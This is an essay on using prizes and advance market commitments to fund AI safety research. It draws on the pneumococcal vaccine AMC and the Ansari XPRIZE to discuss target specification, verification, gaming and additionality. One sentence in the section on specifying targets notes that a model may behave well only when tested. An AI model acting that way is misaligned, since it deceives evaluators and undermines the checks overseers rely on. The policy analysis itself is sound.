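# Prizes and advance market commitments for AI safety problems

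## Paying for results instead of effort

In pull funding, the funder pays for a research result after someone has produced it. In push funding, the funder pays before or during the work, through grants, salaries and contracts that cover a laboratory's costs. Pull funding shifts the financial risk of failure from the funder to the researchers. When a grant-funded project fails, the scientist has still drawn a salary and the funder has little to show for the money. A team that fails to win a prize has spent its own money, and the funder can use the prize money for something else.

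Governments and charities usually give grants, but official support is growing for pull funding, which pays for results. The White House's report on the state of American research, *Science A New Golden Age* (2026), called it powerful and underused. In *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, the president's science adviser and budget director, Kratsios and Vought (2026), then told federal agencies to run more prizes and to consider advance purchase commitments, provided that suppliers can demonstrate their products "against clearly defined criteria". The Center for Global Development, a think tank that designs such schemes and is seeking backers, hopes that new fortunes from AI will pay for more of them. Delaney, in *AI safety prizes*, asked whether the same money could buy progress on AI safety. That depends heavily on whether anyone can describe and check a safety outcome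 well enough to pay for it.

### Forms of pull funding

In *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms*, Clancy, Esche and colleagues (2026) describe a funding scheme by who gets the money, when they get it and what triggers the payment. A typical project grant pays a chosen applicant, at the start or as costs arise, to work on an agreed question.

An inducement prize pays whoever first or best meets a goal that the funder announced beforehand. Some of these prizes set a fixed target. The Ansari XPRIZE offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a reusable spacecraft to 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. Others rank the contestants. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave $2 million to the fastest driverless vehicle to complete a desert course. Ranking is useful for AI safety because a funder can sometimes rank entries without knowing what a finished solution would look like,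 but the best entry may still be inadequate.

A retroactive prize rewards finished work that judges find valuable in hindsight, without a goal set in advance. It can motivate work only if researchers expect something like it. To form that expectation, they have to see funders reward good work repeatedly, and they still have to guess what the next judges will admire.

An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise to buy, or subsidise purchases of, a future product from any supplier that meets the requirements in a written list called the target product profile. Several suppliers can qualify, and they are paid gradually, as they sell. The standard example is the $1.5 billion that donors committed to pneumococcal vaccines for low-income countries, which Kremer, Levin and Snyder review in *Advance Market Commitments*.

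Tying the money to sales is more complicated than writing a single cheque, but it helps protect the sponsor from paying for a product that buyers won't use. Arnesen and Glennerster illustrate this in *Market Shaping to Combat Climate Change* with an imaginary prize for low-carbon cement. The rules limit carbon and cost and set minimum standards of strength and durability. The winning cement meets them all but sets so slowly that builders won't use it. The sponsor could have added a maximum setting time, but that might have excluded a far cleaner cement that set slightly too slowly. Under an advance market commitment (AMC), the sponsor doesn't have to foresee the problem, because it pays no subsidy if builders refuse the cement. This protection is only as good as the buyers' judgement, and it works for cement because builders quickly find out whether it sets.

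### Why markets undersupply AI safety research

AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of this work concerns alignment, the problem of making a system pursue what its developers or users intend. Other researchers look for ways to get useful work out of systems they do not trust, test models for dangerous abilities, or study how models work internally (interpretability).

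Much of the value of AI safety work goes to people who don't pay for it. If a company finds a reliable way to stop its models from deceiving users and publishes the method, its rivals' customers benefit too, as do people who don't use AI. Economists call something a public good when it is available to everyone and one person's use leaves no less for others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, argue that safety is close enough to a public good that markets provide too little of it. A company bears the whole cost of its safety measures but gets only part of the benefit, and each company or country can wait for others to do the work.

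Vaccines give some idea of how far public value can exceed private reward. The Center for Global Development cites an estimate that the capacity to make three billion courses of Covid-19 vaccine a year was worth about $5,800 per course to the world. Buyers paid between $6 and $40. Any similar estimate for AI safety would be guesswork.

The shortage probably does not affect all safety research equally. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that companies have worked hard on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Companies have their own reasons to improve this method because it also makes their products better. Trout expects the shortfall in exploratory research, where the costs come early and the findings leak to competitors. This is a standard inference from how such research works,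 not a measurement of how much is missing. The same reasoning supports public spending on basic science.

If markets supply too little safety research, a grant can fill the gap as well as a prize can. The case for pull funding therefore needs a further argument, usually one about information.

### What researchers know and funders do not

A funder often knows what it wants but has little idea who can deliver it. Researchers know more about their own chances, but they have an incentive to exaggerate them in grant applications. Arnesen and Glennerster imagine a government with $500 million to spend on demonstration plants for near-zero-carbon cement. Each firm knows how far its research has got, but the government sees only the firms' confident claims, so it may well fund hopeless projects and reject good ones.

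Firms competing for a prize pay for their own failures, so a firm that privately rates its chances as poor will stay out. Kremer (2001), in *Creating Markets for New Vaccines Part I*, argued that if the public pays only for a vaccine that works, companies and scientists will pick projects with a reasonable chance of producing one. He confined the argument to the later, applied stages of research and thought that government-directed programmes might suit basic research well. The White House report similarly finds the case for pull funding strongest when the goal is clear but the route is not, and weak for open-ended, curiosity-driven research.

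That line is awkward for AI safety. According to Trout, several of the field's main branches hardly existed before 2020, and some researchers think it will need scientific breakthroughs as well as refinements of existing work. The information argument also assumes that researchers can judge their own chances of success. Someone working on a new cement can make a fair guess, but someone with a new idea about alignment may know no more than the funder about whether it will work.

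### When a team should enter

The decision to compete comes down to a short piece of arithmetic. Take a risk-neutral team, which is to say one that cares only about its average return and does not mind gambling. It should enter if

p × V / (1 + r)^t > c

where p is its chance of winning, V is the prize, r is the annual return it needs on its money, t is the number of years until payment, and c is the cost of trying, in today's money. The chance of winning allows for rivals, so it falls as more good teams join.

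Suppose the prize is $10 million, a team has a 10% chance of winning, and the attempt costs $0.8 million. If the sponsor pays immediately, the expected prize is $1 million and the team should enter. If the sponsor pays in four years and the team needs a 20% annual return, the expected prize is worth only about $0.48 million today, so the team should not enter. To make entry worthwhile, the sponsor would have to raise the prize to more than $16.6 million. With immediate payment, any prize above $8 million would have been enough.

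The Center for Global Development's *How Big Should a Pull Incentive Be?* works through an advance market commitment for a vaccine that would cut methane from livestock. It assumes that each attempt has a 3% chance of success and costs $1.8 million in today's money. A 70% chance of at least one success therefore takes about 40 independent attempts, or about $72 million of research. The headline commitment is $952 million, mostly because the payments arrive years later and firms discount them at 8% a year. It drops to $702 million if the fund earns 2% before paying out.

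Some funders might welcome a delay in payment. Delaney suggests that if investments are growing very fast, a donor who pays later could get more than twice as much for the money. A reader replied that this works only if the donor expects a higher return than the contestants do. Contestants who could double their own money in a year will value next year's prize at half. The reader is right, and many teams lose more by waiting than the funder gains. Clancy and colleagues note that firms, start-ups and university laboratories usually pay more for capital than governments do, so a long wait can exclude a team that has the best idea but no savings.

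*Push and Pull Funding for Social Innovation* (Sayed and Snyder, 2026) adds an upfront payment to the entry condition. In its model, a firm enters if the upfront payment, plus its chance of success times the reward, at least covers its cost. An unconditional grant therefore selects teams by cost alone, whereas a prize selects them by cost relative to their chance of success. The team above has a 10% chance of success and a cost of $0.8 million. A weaker team might have a 2% chance and a cost of $0.5 million. An unconditional grant of $0.8 million attracts both, and the weaker team comes out $0.3 million ahead whether or not it succeeds. A $10 million prize with immediate payment is worth $1 million to the stronger team but only $0.2 million to the weaker one, which stays out because that is less than its cost.

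Prizes also overpay, when a team is likely to succeed. A team with a 50% chance and the same $0.8 million cost would expect $5 million from that prize. Sayed and Snyder find that the cheapest scheme almost always includes some pull funding, and often some push as well. If the funder must choose, push is cheaper when the funder wants success to be very likely or when few firms could do the work, because no affordable prize will attract the firms with the lowest chance of success. Covid-19 vaccines were an example. Each day of delay did so much harm that even doubtful candidates were worth supporting, and Arnesen and Glennerster report that economists advised the American government to pay for manufacturing capacity in advance instead of offering an AMC. Someone who thinks that little time is left to solve alignment might prefer push funding for the same reason.

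Sayed and Snyder's results all depend on the large assumption that the funder can specify the innovation exactly in advance. This simplification is harmless for vaccines, but in AI safety most of the dispute is about whether funders can do this.

### The argument in five premises

The case for using pull funding on AI safety can be put like this:

1. The funder can state the target.
2. Someone can check whether an entry has met it.
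3. The check resists gaming.
4. Researchers believe the promise.
5. The money changes what people do.

If all five conditions hold, a funder can promise money for a safety outcome and expect to get safety improvements that would not have happened otherwise. Each condition can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and different forms of pull funding depend more on different conditions. A retroactive prize, for example, needs no target in advance, but researchers have to trust judges who may not have been appointed yet.

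Gaming means meeting the letter of the rules without delivering what the funder wanted. It need not involve cheating, and the maker of the slow-setting cement may have been perfectly honest. A check that works well on ordinary research can fail once a large sum depends on passing it, because people start tailoring their work to the check. Gaming therefore needs its own premise, separate from whether anyone can do the checking at all.

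Researchers need to trust the sponsor's promise because they spend money before they are paid. Once they have spent it, the sponsor could save money by finding fault with the result. In Part II of *Creating Markets for New Vaccines*, Kremer argues that, given sound legal language, credibility depends mainly on the rules for eligibility and pricing, and much less on whether the sponsor puts the money in a separate account. Clancy and colleagues argue that vague targets make it easier for a sponsor to claim that the work fell short, and give a court little basis for settling the dispute. A badly stated target may therefore reward the wrong thing, and it also gives good teams a reason to doubt that they will be paid.

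Economists call the last premise additionality, meaning the part of a result that would not have happened without the funding. A prize can fail to produce additional results because it is too small. Arnesen and Glennerster doubt that $100 million for a new cement chemistry would attract many entrants when a single plant costs $1 billion. A prize can also fail because the work would have happened anyway, which is a real possibility wherever AI companies have commercial reasons to do it.

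A vaccine meets most of these requirements fairly easily. Clancy and colleagues suggest, as a sample target, a vaccine at least 75% effective against two genera (broad groups) of coronavirus. Clinical trials can measure that, and regulators have long experience judging such trials. A vaccine also works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, so a good trial result is decent evidence of how it will perform in the clinic. Sponsors and suppliers can still disagree about price and quantity, but both know roughly what product they are negotiating over.

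"An aligned AI" is a much worse thing to try to buy. Clancy and colleagues use AI safety as their example of a problem that a policymaker can name without being able to describe a verifiably safe system or how to test for one. An aligned system has to behave well in situations that nobody has listed, possibly when it is more capable than the people checking it. Good behaviour in a test is also weaker evidence than a good result in a vaccine trial, because a model may have learned to behave well only in tests.

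Some targets in safety research are easier. Delaney thinks a funder could write detailed requirements for hardware that verifies what a data centre is doing, but is pessimistic about writing them for alignment or even a narrow part of it. One fallback Delaney considers is a prize of perhaps billions of dollars that pays out when a diverse panel of safety researchers agrees, with high certainty, that someone has solved alignment. A team deciding whether to enter would still need a figure for p, which would mean estimating its chance of persuading a panel whose members may not yet know what would persuade them.

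## Advance market commitments and the pneumococcal vaccine

Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia, meningitis and blood infections. In 2007 the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that it killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. Rich countries had had an infant vaccine since 2000, but it cost too much for poor countries and did not cover several strains common in Africa and Asia. Also in 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to the first AMC, to subsidise better vaccines for poor countries. A vaccine is fairly easy to specify and test, so the scheme is a good example of how pull funding performs when defining and checking a solution is not the main difficulty.

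### The hold-up problem

A vaccine maker has to build a factory before it can sell a dose. Once the maker has spent the money, a buyer with enough bargaining power can push the price down towards just the cost of running the factory, and the maker will usually accept because a little revenue is better than none. Economists call this a hold-up problem. A firm that expects it builds a small factory or none at all. Patents help little, since the patients are poor and the agencies that buy for them are under public pressure to bargain hard.

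In 2004 Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed the AMC as a remedy. Donors pay the firm a top-up on each dose, which repays its investment, and in return the firm agrees to cap the price it charges. Poor countries can then adopt a vaccine without fearing that it will become unaffordable when the donors' money runs out.

Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, set out the problem in a formal model. Let c be the cost of producing a dose, κ the cost of the factory capacity behind that dose, and β the share of the gains from trade that the firm can win in bargaining. If the donors owned the firm, they would add capacity until one more dose was worth only c + κ to them. An independent firm pays all of κ but gets only a fraction β of the gains, so it stops earlier, when one more dose is still worth

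c + κ/β

Suppose c and κ are $1 each and the firm wins half the gains. It stops expanding when an extra dose is worth $3 to the donors, although any dose worth more than $2 would cover its full cost. The children who would have received the doses worth between $2 and $3 are not vaccinated.

### Tying the money to capacity

Kremer and colleagues show that the obvious remedy, a fund that pays a fixed subsidy on every dose until the money runs out, can fail completely when there is only one supplier. A $1.5 billion fund that pays $3.50 a dose covers about 430 million doses before interest. A firm that makes 43 million doses a year empties the fund in about ten years, and a firm with twice the capacity empties it in about five. Both firms collect the whole fund, so the bigger factory only brings the money in sooner. If the unspent part of the fund earns interest at the market rate, and the interest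 stays in the fund, the firm gains nothing by collecting sooner.

In the model, the firm's profit under this scheme is

π(Q) + βF

where Q is its capacity, π(Q) is the profit it would make without an AMC, and F is the size of the fund. The second term does not depend on Q. The firm therefore picks the same capacity as it would have picked anyway, and the donors get no extra vaccine for their money. Adding competitors does not rescue the scheme, at least under the bargaining rules that the economists assume.

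The solution is to make each firm's share of the fund depend on how much it supplies. If the donors want T doses a year in total, a monopolist that supplies Q of them can claim only Q/T of the fund, and its profit becomes

π(Q) + βF × Q/T

Each extra dose of annual capacity now earns the firm more, up to the target. In the model, a contract that pays only if the firm reaches a set output works even better. Kremer and colleagues note that the American government's Covid-19 contract with Pfizer, worth about $2 billion for the first 100 million doses, was much like that kind of contract.

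The three economists have a stake in the argument. They belonged to the expert group that advised the pneumococcal donors to drop the plain subsidy and require supply commitments, and they published the model years later. Anyone can check their algebra, so their involvement matters more when they judge the results.

### Close and distant targets

A target is close if the product is nearly finished when the funder makes the promise, and distant if it still needs basic research. The pneumococcal vaccine was a close target because vaccines covering the strains common in developing countries were in late-stage trials by 2007. The main uncertainty was whether their makers would build enough capacity to supply poor countries as well as rich ones.

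Kremer and Glennerster were originally thinking about distant targets such as a malaria vaccine, for which a plain per-dose subsidy makes more sense. A firm deciding whether to begin research compares the cost of research with the whole reward, π(Q) + βF. A bigger fund therefore makes research more attractive, even if the subsidy is so badly designed that it wouldn't lead a firm with a finished vaccine to build a larger factory.

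When a product is distant, the funder's main information problem is judging which ideas will work. Published trials make this easier once a product is close, but by then the firm has a good idea of its production costs and the funder doesn't. The expert group interviewed people in the industry and hired consultants but still could not narrow the range of plausible costs very far, which led to the later argument about price.

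There were also political reasons for choosing a close target. In their review of the scheme, Kremer and colleagues point out that politicians want successes while they are still in office, and that firms with a nearly finished product have more reason to lobby than firms with an early idea.

### What the firms signed

Gavi, an international alliance that finances vaccines for low-income countries, ran the scheme. The UN children's agency UNICEF bought the vaccine, and the World Bank held the donors' payments. Under the terms described in Gavi's *How the pneumococcal AMC works*, a manufacturer committed to supply a fixed number of doses every year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, it received a share of the $1.5 billion equal to its annual commitment divided by 200 million, the number of doses that the 73 eligible countries were expected to need each year.

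GSK and Pfizer signed the first contracts in 2010, each for 30 million doses a year. The consultancy Dalberg evaluated the design for Gavi in *The Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2013), which reports a top-up of $3.50 a dose on the first 21% of the doses in each contract.

| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the fund | 30 million ÷ 200 million | 15% |
| Top-up money | 15% of $1.5 billion | $225 million |
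| Doses that earn a top-up | $225 million ÷ $3.50 | about 64 million |
| Doses in the contract | 30 million × 10 years | 300 million |
| Ordinary payments at the cap | 300 million × $3.50 | $1.05 billion |
| Average revenue per dose | $1.275 billion ÷ 300 million | $4.25 |

The firm gets $7 a dose for roughly the first two years' supply and $3.50 for the rest. Spread over the whole contract, the subsidy averages 75 cents a dose. More than four-fifths of the firm's revenue comes from ordinary purchases, which Gavi pays for with some help from the recipient countries.

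Those purchases were far from certain. Dalberg calculated that firm purchase guarantees covered only 6% of the contracts' value, and both GSK and Pfizer considered the guarantees too small to affect their decisions. If countries had not asked for the vaccine, or if Gavi had not raised enough money from its own donors, the firms would have been left with unused capacity. The suppliers still bore much of the risk, even though the donors' promise was legally binding.

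### What counted as a vaccine

The target product profile set out which strains a vaccine had to cover and how makers had to package it for use in poor countries. The older vaccine covered seven strains, but not types 1 and 5, which are important in Africa and South-East Asia. GSK's new vaccine covered ten strains and Pfizer's covered thirteen.

A vaccine first had to pass WHO prequalification, the review that UN agencies rely on when they buy medicines and vaccines. An independent committee then decided whether it met the profile. Once the committee approved it, UNICEF could sign a full supply contract, and payment followed as countries ordered doses.

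The donors paid for doses with known properties and relied on medical evidence to connect those doses with fewer deaths, so nobody had to count the lives a shipment saved before paying for it. This made verification easy and gave the firms a standard they could plan around. The approach also depended on years of earlier research into the disease and this type of vaccine.

Even so, the profile caused some trouble. Dalberg reports delays and frustration over multi-dose vials without preservative, because health workers had little established practice for using them. The profile had almost no influence on the GSK and Pfizer vaccines, which were already well advanced. Other manufacturers found it a useful guide, although competition gave them reason to aim above the minimum. The evaluations contain no sign that anyone exploited the profile to sell a poor vaccine.

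### More doses and wider coverage

Vaccine supply to the eligible countries rose from 3 million doses in 2010 to about 150 million a year from 2016. Kremer and colleagues report that by 2020 the programme had immunised more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. By 2018 nearly half the target children in the eligible countries were getting all their doses, a higher rate than in the rest of the world, even though India had only begun a limited programme in 2017.

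The vaccine was also good value. At the initial prices, it cost about $83 to prevent one disability-adjusted life year (DALY), a measure that combines years lost to early death with years lived in poor health.

These are all results of vaccination, and the AMC was only one of the reasons the vaccination happened. Gavi had already decided in 2006 to support the vaccine. Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), an earlier evaluation for Gavi, found that Gavi had spent $1.184 billion of its other funds on the vaccine by March 2015, compared with $851 million from the AMC. WHO had recommended the vaccine, and both manufacturers had planned some expansion before the AMC began. Kremer and colleagues say they have no valid counterfactual, so they cannot know when the vaccines would have reached these countries without the AMC, or at what price.

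The economists compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea in infants, which Gavi supported over a similar period without an AMC. For each vaccine and each year after its introduction, they divided coverage in the eligible countries by coverage worldwide. The ratio reached one, meaning the poorer countries had caught up, almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. They then multiplied each year's gap between the two ratios by global pneumococcal coverage and by the number of infants in the eligible countries, and added up the years. On this calculation, if the pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have been immunised and more than 12 million DALYs would have been lost.

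Rotavirus was a reasonable choice. Of the other five vaccine programmes the economists considered, three used older vaccines and one used a vaccine that many rich countries don't give. The fifth used the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), but health workers give it to older children, who are harder to reach.

A shortage of rotavirus vaccine during part of the period complicates the comparison. The economists count the shortage in the AMC's favour, because it suggests that firms expand more slowly without an AMC. But officials and experts interviewed by Gavi's evaluators said the shortage also pushed some countries towards the pneumococcal vaccine. If so, some of the 67 million difference between the two programmes had nothing to do with the AMC, and the AMC's own contribution may have been a good deal smaller.

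The AMC's effect could be much smaller and still justify the money. If the AMC deserves credit for only a tenth of the 12 million DALYs, and is charged with the entire $1.5 billion plus the price of the extra doses, each DALY costs about $1,300. That is below $1,638, the average income per person in the eligible countries in 2009, so WHO's standard would treat it as highly cost-effective. The standard is generous, and other health programmes do better, but the AMC would still meet it even if the rotavirus comparison greatly overstated its effect.

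### Shortages and weak competition

Gavi commissioned another evaluation from Dalberg when the pilot ended in 2020. The evaluators interviewed 71 experts and compared the pneumococcal vaccine with three others that Gavi supported, against rotavirus, HPV and *Haemophilus influenzae* type b (Hib). According to Gavi's summary, the AMC increased supply and probably raised coverage, but there were early shortages, price competition was weak, and there was no evidence that the AMC had sped up research on new vaccines.

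The full report, Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021), supports the view that the AMC increased supply. GSK told the evaluators that the AMC had given it the confidence to invest $400 million in production. More than half of the 73 countries adopted the vaccine within four years, whereas the Hib and rotavirus vaccines took seven and eight years. Yet few national officials had heard much about the AMC. Their reasons for adopting the vaccine were the burden of disease, Gavi's encouragement and the availability of doses. If the AMC sped up adoption, it probably did so mainly by making more vaccine available, and perhaps by giving Gavi a reason to promote it.

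Nearly every country that wanted to introduce the vaccine in 2012 or 2013 had to wait, partly because of shortages. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) reports in *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) that supply fell short by up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, 23 countries postponed their programmes, and an estimated 26 million children were born without access to the vaccine.

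The shortage came partly from manufacturing trouble at GSK and partly from the way the donors tried to encourage competition. Gavi's *1st supply agreements* records that UNICEF chose not to award the full quantities it expected countries to need, because it was keeping some back for new manufacturers. Boston Consulting Group concluded that GSK and Pfizer expanded less aggressively as a result. The third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, did not enter the market until 2020, five years later than planned.

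The forecasts later caused the opposite problem. In every year except 2011, Gavi and UNICEF initially planned for more doses than they shipped. GSK and Pfizer were left holding stock, and both came to rely on their own forecasts instead. An AMC works by making firms confident that they will have customers, so a sponsor that keeps overestimating demand makes its next commitment less credible.

The top-up did little to encourage lower prices. It covered the difference between a firm's price and $7 until the firm had used up its share of the fund. A firm that charged less therefore received its subsidy faster, but the total was the same. Over the decade GSK's price fell from $3.50 to $3.05, and Pfizer's to $2.90. The Serum Institute then charged $2.

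### Did the donors pay too much?

MSF thinks the donors paid far too much. It argues that the scheme was badly aimed from the start, because a pneumococcal vaccine already existed and the obstacle was its price. GSK and Pfizer received $1.238 billion, or 82% of the fund. According to MSF, the designers knew too little about the firms' costs to negotiate properly, and a lower price might still have persuaded both firms to take part. MSF's *US$262 million subsidy should not go to pharma giants Pfizer and GSK* (2019) urged Gavi's board to stop payments from the remaining money. The Serum Institute eventually got $75 million, and the donors moved about $200 million to Covid-19 vaccines and Gavi's regular pneumococcal programme.

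Kremer and colleagues reply that the right benchmark is the firm's reservation price, the lowest price at which it would agree to take part, rather than manufacturing cost. The reservation price can be well above the cost of making a dose, because the firm also has to pay for its factory and may fear that richer countries will demand the same discount. A donor who is unsure should err on the high side, because offering too little could leave millions of children without the vaccine, which is worse than wasting some money.

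They quantify this by comparing the actual $3.50 price cap with a $2 cap. If the donors could have used the savings to prevent DALYs at $1,638 each, a 1.5% risk of losing the manufacturers would have been enough to make the lower cap a mistake.

That conclusion depends heavily on what else the money could have bought. If the alternative was a health programme that prevented a DALY for $150, the lower price would have been worth trying at any risk up to about 25%. If the alternative was as cost-effective as the pneumococcal vaccine itself, at $83 per DALY, that limit rises to nearly 90%. Gavi specialises in buying cheap and effective vaccines, so the less favourable comparisons deserve more weight than the economists give them.

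Dalberg's simulations help explain why the donors paid what they did. At a cap of $3.50, a high-cost manufacturer had about a 60% chance of taking part. A low-cost manufacturer that sold 750 million doses at that price could have earned a normal return, which Dalberg put at 10% to 20% a year, without any top-up. Because the donors wanted two suppliers, for security, and a single price cap for both, they had to overpay the low-cost manufacturer to attract the high-cost one.

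The economists accept part of this. They infer that at least one of the two firms would probably have joined for less than $3.50, because both went on supplying the vaccine at around $3 or less. MSF is probably right that some of the subsidy was unnecessary, but the donors may not have been able to know that in advance, since the firms kept their costs private. With pull funding, a funder can avoid paying for failed projects but still won't know how little a successful firm would have accepted for the work.

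### The distant target that nobody tested

The pneumococcal AMC was a poor test of whether a promise to buy can speed up research. The GSK and Pfizer vaccines were nearly finished when the donors chose the disease, and Boston Consulting Group reports that nobody involved expected the AMC to speed them up. The manufacturers with less advanced vaccines are a slightly better test, and their record is discouraging. All five manufacturers interviewed for the final evaluation said the AMC had not noticeably sped up their work on new vaccines. The Serum Institute finished its vaccine late, despite a Gates Foundation grant and the prospect of the subsidy.

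In one modest success, GSK and Pfizer both developed four-dose vials, which are cheaper to transport and easier to keep cold. The vials required new formulations and clinical studies, and one of the firms told the evaluators that it probably wouldn't have made the investment without the AMC. So the AMC did prompt some development work, though on a product the firm already knew how to make.

The pneumococcal case doesn't show that AMCs can't work for distant targets. The eligible countries made up only about a tenth of the world market for pneumococcal vaccine by value, and most firms were developing theirs for other reasons. A large commitment might have a quite different effect on the development of a malaria vaccine, which has few rich customers. Boston Consulting Group suggests combining several kinds of funding for early and technically difficult products. Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim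 (2025), who also examined the American Covid-19 programme in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, see strong promise in AMCs but think they need support from other measures.

Donors who choose a distant target will face decisions that the pneumococcal donors could avoid, such as how many winners to pay. Reserving money for later entrants may eventually lower prices, but it also shrinks the reward for the firm that solves the problem first, which matters much more when nobody has solved it yet.

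Another problem is how to specify a product that doesn't exist yet. Dalberg gives the example of pneumococcal protein vaccines, a newer approach whose basic science was still changing while firms were developing the products. A sponsor that writes loose requirements may have to pay for something useless, but if it keeps the right to interpret them strictly, the hold-up problem returns.

An AMC can leave the decision to the buyer, as with the slow-setting cement, by charging the recipient country a small part of the price. Kremer and colleagues call this copayment a kill switch. The donor can't be relied on to reject a useless product, because once its money is locked in the fund, it may be better off approving the product and bargaining with the firm over the proceeds. A country that has to spend its own money will refuse a vaccine that does nothing for it. The firm knows this from the start,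 so it has a reason to do the expensive research needed for a vaccine that works.

The copayment in the pneumococcal scheme was 20 cents a dose. Kremer and colleagues think a lower one might have been better, since it could have persuaded large countries such as India to join sooner, and there was little danger of anyone buying a useless vaccine. A copayment would matter more for a distant target, where the danger of buying something useless is greater.

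## Inducement prizes and the record of XPRIZE

Under an AMC, buyers can refuse a useless product and save the sponsor's money. The sponsor of an inducement prize owes the money as soon as an entry satisfies the rules, so the rules have to cover everything the sponsor cares about. Advocates of prizes usually point to XPRIZE, an American foundation whose first competition led to a privately built spacecraft reaching space twice in 2004. Nobody disputes that the winner met the rules, but it is much harder to say how much of the work would have happened without the prize.

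### The parts of a prize

An inducement prize needs a goal, a deadline, a purse, a rule for choosing the winner, and terms that settle who owns the invention. Kay (2011), in *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government*, advises sponsors to leave the goal loose enough for unexpected approaches, but warns that a looser goal makes it harder to predict what they will get. The deadline lets the sponsor take its money back if nobody succeeds, but a deadline that is too short shuts out teams that need time to develop something new.

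Ownership of the winning invention can matter more than the size of the prize, though it gets less attention. A winner who keeps the rights can sell or license the invention, perhaps for much more than the prize. A sponsor who wants everyone to use the result may require publication, but the prize must then be large enough to make up for the winner's lost income.

Rethink Priorities, a research group, explains in *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation* that a prize is usually a lump sum for an innovation, whereas an AMC pays by the unit and so encourages production. SpaceShipOne, which won the first XPRIZE, made its last flight on the day it won, so an AMC that paid per spaceflight would have paid SpaceShipOne's owners very little.

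### The Ansari XPRIZE

XPRIZE launched the $10 million competition in May 1996. HowStuffWorks' *Behind the X Prize* gives the rules for the two flights to 100 kilometres. The craft had to have room for three adults, each up to 188 centimetres tall and 90 kilograms, and return them unhurt. Between flights, the team could replace no more than 10% of the craft's parts, excluding fuel. The offer expired on 1 January 2005.

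The limit on parts stopped teams from rebuilding most of their craft between flights and still calling it reusable. According to Darling, in *Ansari X prize*, the organisers later allowed a single pilot to fly with ballast in place of the two passengers. This was a sensible way to test an experimental rocket, though it meant that the winner never had to carry a passenger.

The result was simple to check. SpaceShipOne made its second qualifying flight on 4 October 2004, and AVweb's *SpaceShipOne, Ansari X Prize Winner* (2004) reports that the chief on-site judge gave its altitude as 367,442 feet, or about 112 kilometres. The engineer Burt Rutan designed the craft, and Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, funded it.

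The prize was meant to open space to private travellers, which took much longer than winning it. Virgin Galactic licensed the technology soon after the win, but XPRIZE dates the company's first commercial service mission to 2023, nineteen years later. That mission reached about 85 kilometres, too low to qualify for the prize. The organisers had set a precise goal and checked properly that it was met, but the result was a demonstration well short of a working industry.

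### Why the teams entered

The competition drew 26 teams from seven countries, according to XPRIZE's *Mojave Aerospace Ventures Wins The Competition That Started It All*. Hoyt and Phills (2007), in *X PRIZE Foundation*, put the teams' combined spending at more than $100 million, an average of more than $3.8 million each. If every team had an equal chance of winning the $10 million prize, each team's expected winnings were about $0.38 million.

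By the entry condition in the first section, the average team needed a 38% chance of winning for the purse alone to justify its spending. Only one of the 26 teams could win, so the average chance was at most about 4%.

Overconfidence might explain some of this, since each team may have thought it was far better than the others. Teams also spend in stages, and one that has already spent $3 million will sensibly spend another $1 million if that gives it a good chance at $10 million. But neither explains the winner's spending, which Kay reports was about $30 million. The winner would have lost $20 million on the purse even if it had been certain of success from the start.

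The winner's large spending also makes the average misleading. The other 25 teams spent roughly $70 million in total, an average of $2.8 million each, though some probably spent very little. Even so, a team spending that average needed a 28% chance of winning to break even.

The entrants must have wanted something besides the prize money. Kay concluded from questionnaires, documents and interviews with participants that reputation, knowledge and business opportunities may attract unconventional entrants more than the money does. For a later book, *Technological Innovation and Prize Incentives*, Kay also studied teams in the Google Lunar XPRIZE through interviews, questionnaires and workplace visits. Self-reported motives are weak evidence, since few inventors like to say they competed for the money, but in this case the financial accounts support them.

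XPRIZE had planned for this. One of its managers told Kay that the purse was meant to interest enthusiasts without being large enough to attract the traditional aerospace companies. Some of the experts Kay consulted recommend a purse of only a quarter to a third of the expected development cost. That advice assumes sales or publicity will make up the rest. If nobody wants to buy the result and few people would notice it, the prize would have to cover much more of the cost.

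Some winners do make money on the purse. Stanford University's team won $2 million from DARPA in 2005 with a driverless car that cost about $500,000, as its leader estimated in Tweney's *Eyes on the Prize*. At that cost, the team needed a 25% chance of winning to break even on average, but if all 23 finalists had been equally likely to win, its chance would have been about 4%. The estimate also may not include the existing university staff and equipment that the team could use.

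### The tenfold leverage claim

The teams spent about $100 million in pursuit of $10 million, but that ratio greatly overstates what the sponsor's money achieved. Supporters of the prize call it tenfold leverage, and people who want an AI safety XPRIZE often cite it.

Part of the problem is double counting. The sponsor's $10 million prize reimbursed some of the winner's spending, so outsiders bore at most $90 million of the $100 million that teams spent. A claim that the competition produced $110 million of research adds the prize to the teams' spending and so counts the same $10 million twice.

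The larger problem is the missing counterfactual. Let S be the teams' total spending, V the purse, and a the share of the spending that would not have happened without the prize. The extra outside money per dollar of purse is

(a × S − V) / V

With S at $100 million and V at $10 million, the ratio is nine if the prize caused all the spending and four if it caused half. If it caused a tenth, the ratio is zero, because the sponsor paid $10 million for $10 million of extra work. Nobody has measured this share, a, for the Ansari competition. Some entrants were trying to start spaceflight businesses and presumably would have spent something on them anyway.

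Rethink Priorities found figures for the leverage of inducement prizes ranging from 2 to 50. It guessed, with 80% confidence, that the leverage of an average large prize was between 2 and 10, but the reviewers had not vetted the underlying figures. Because the guess is based on gross spending, it does not exclude money that teams would have spent without the prize, and using a wide range does not correct for this.

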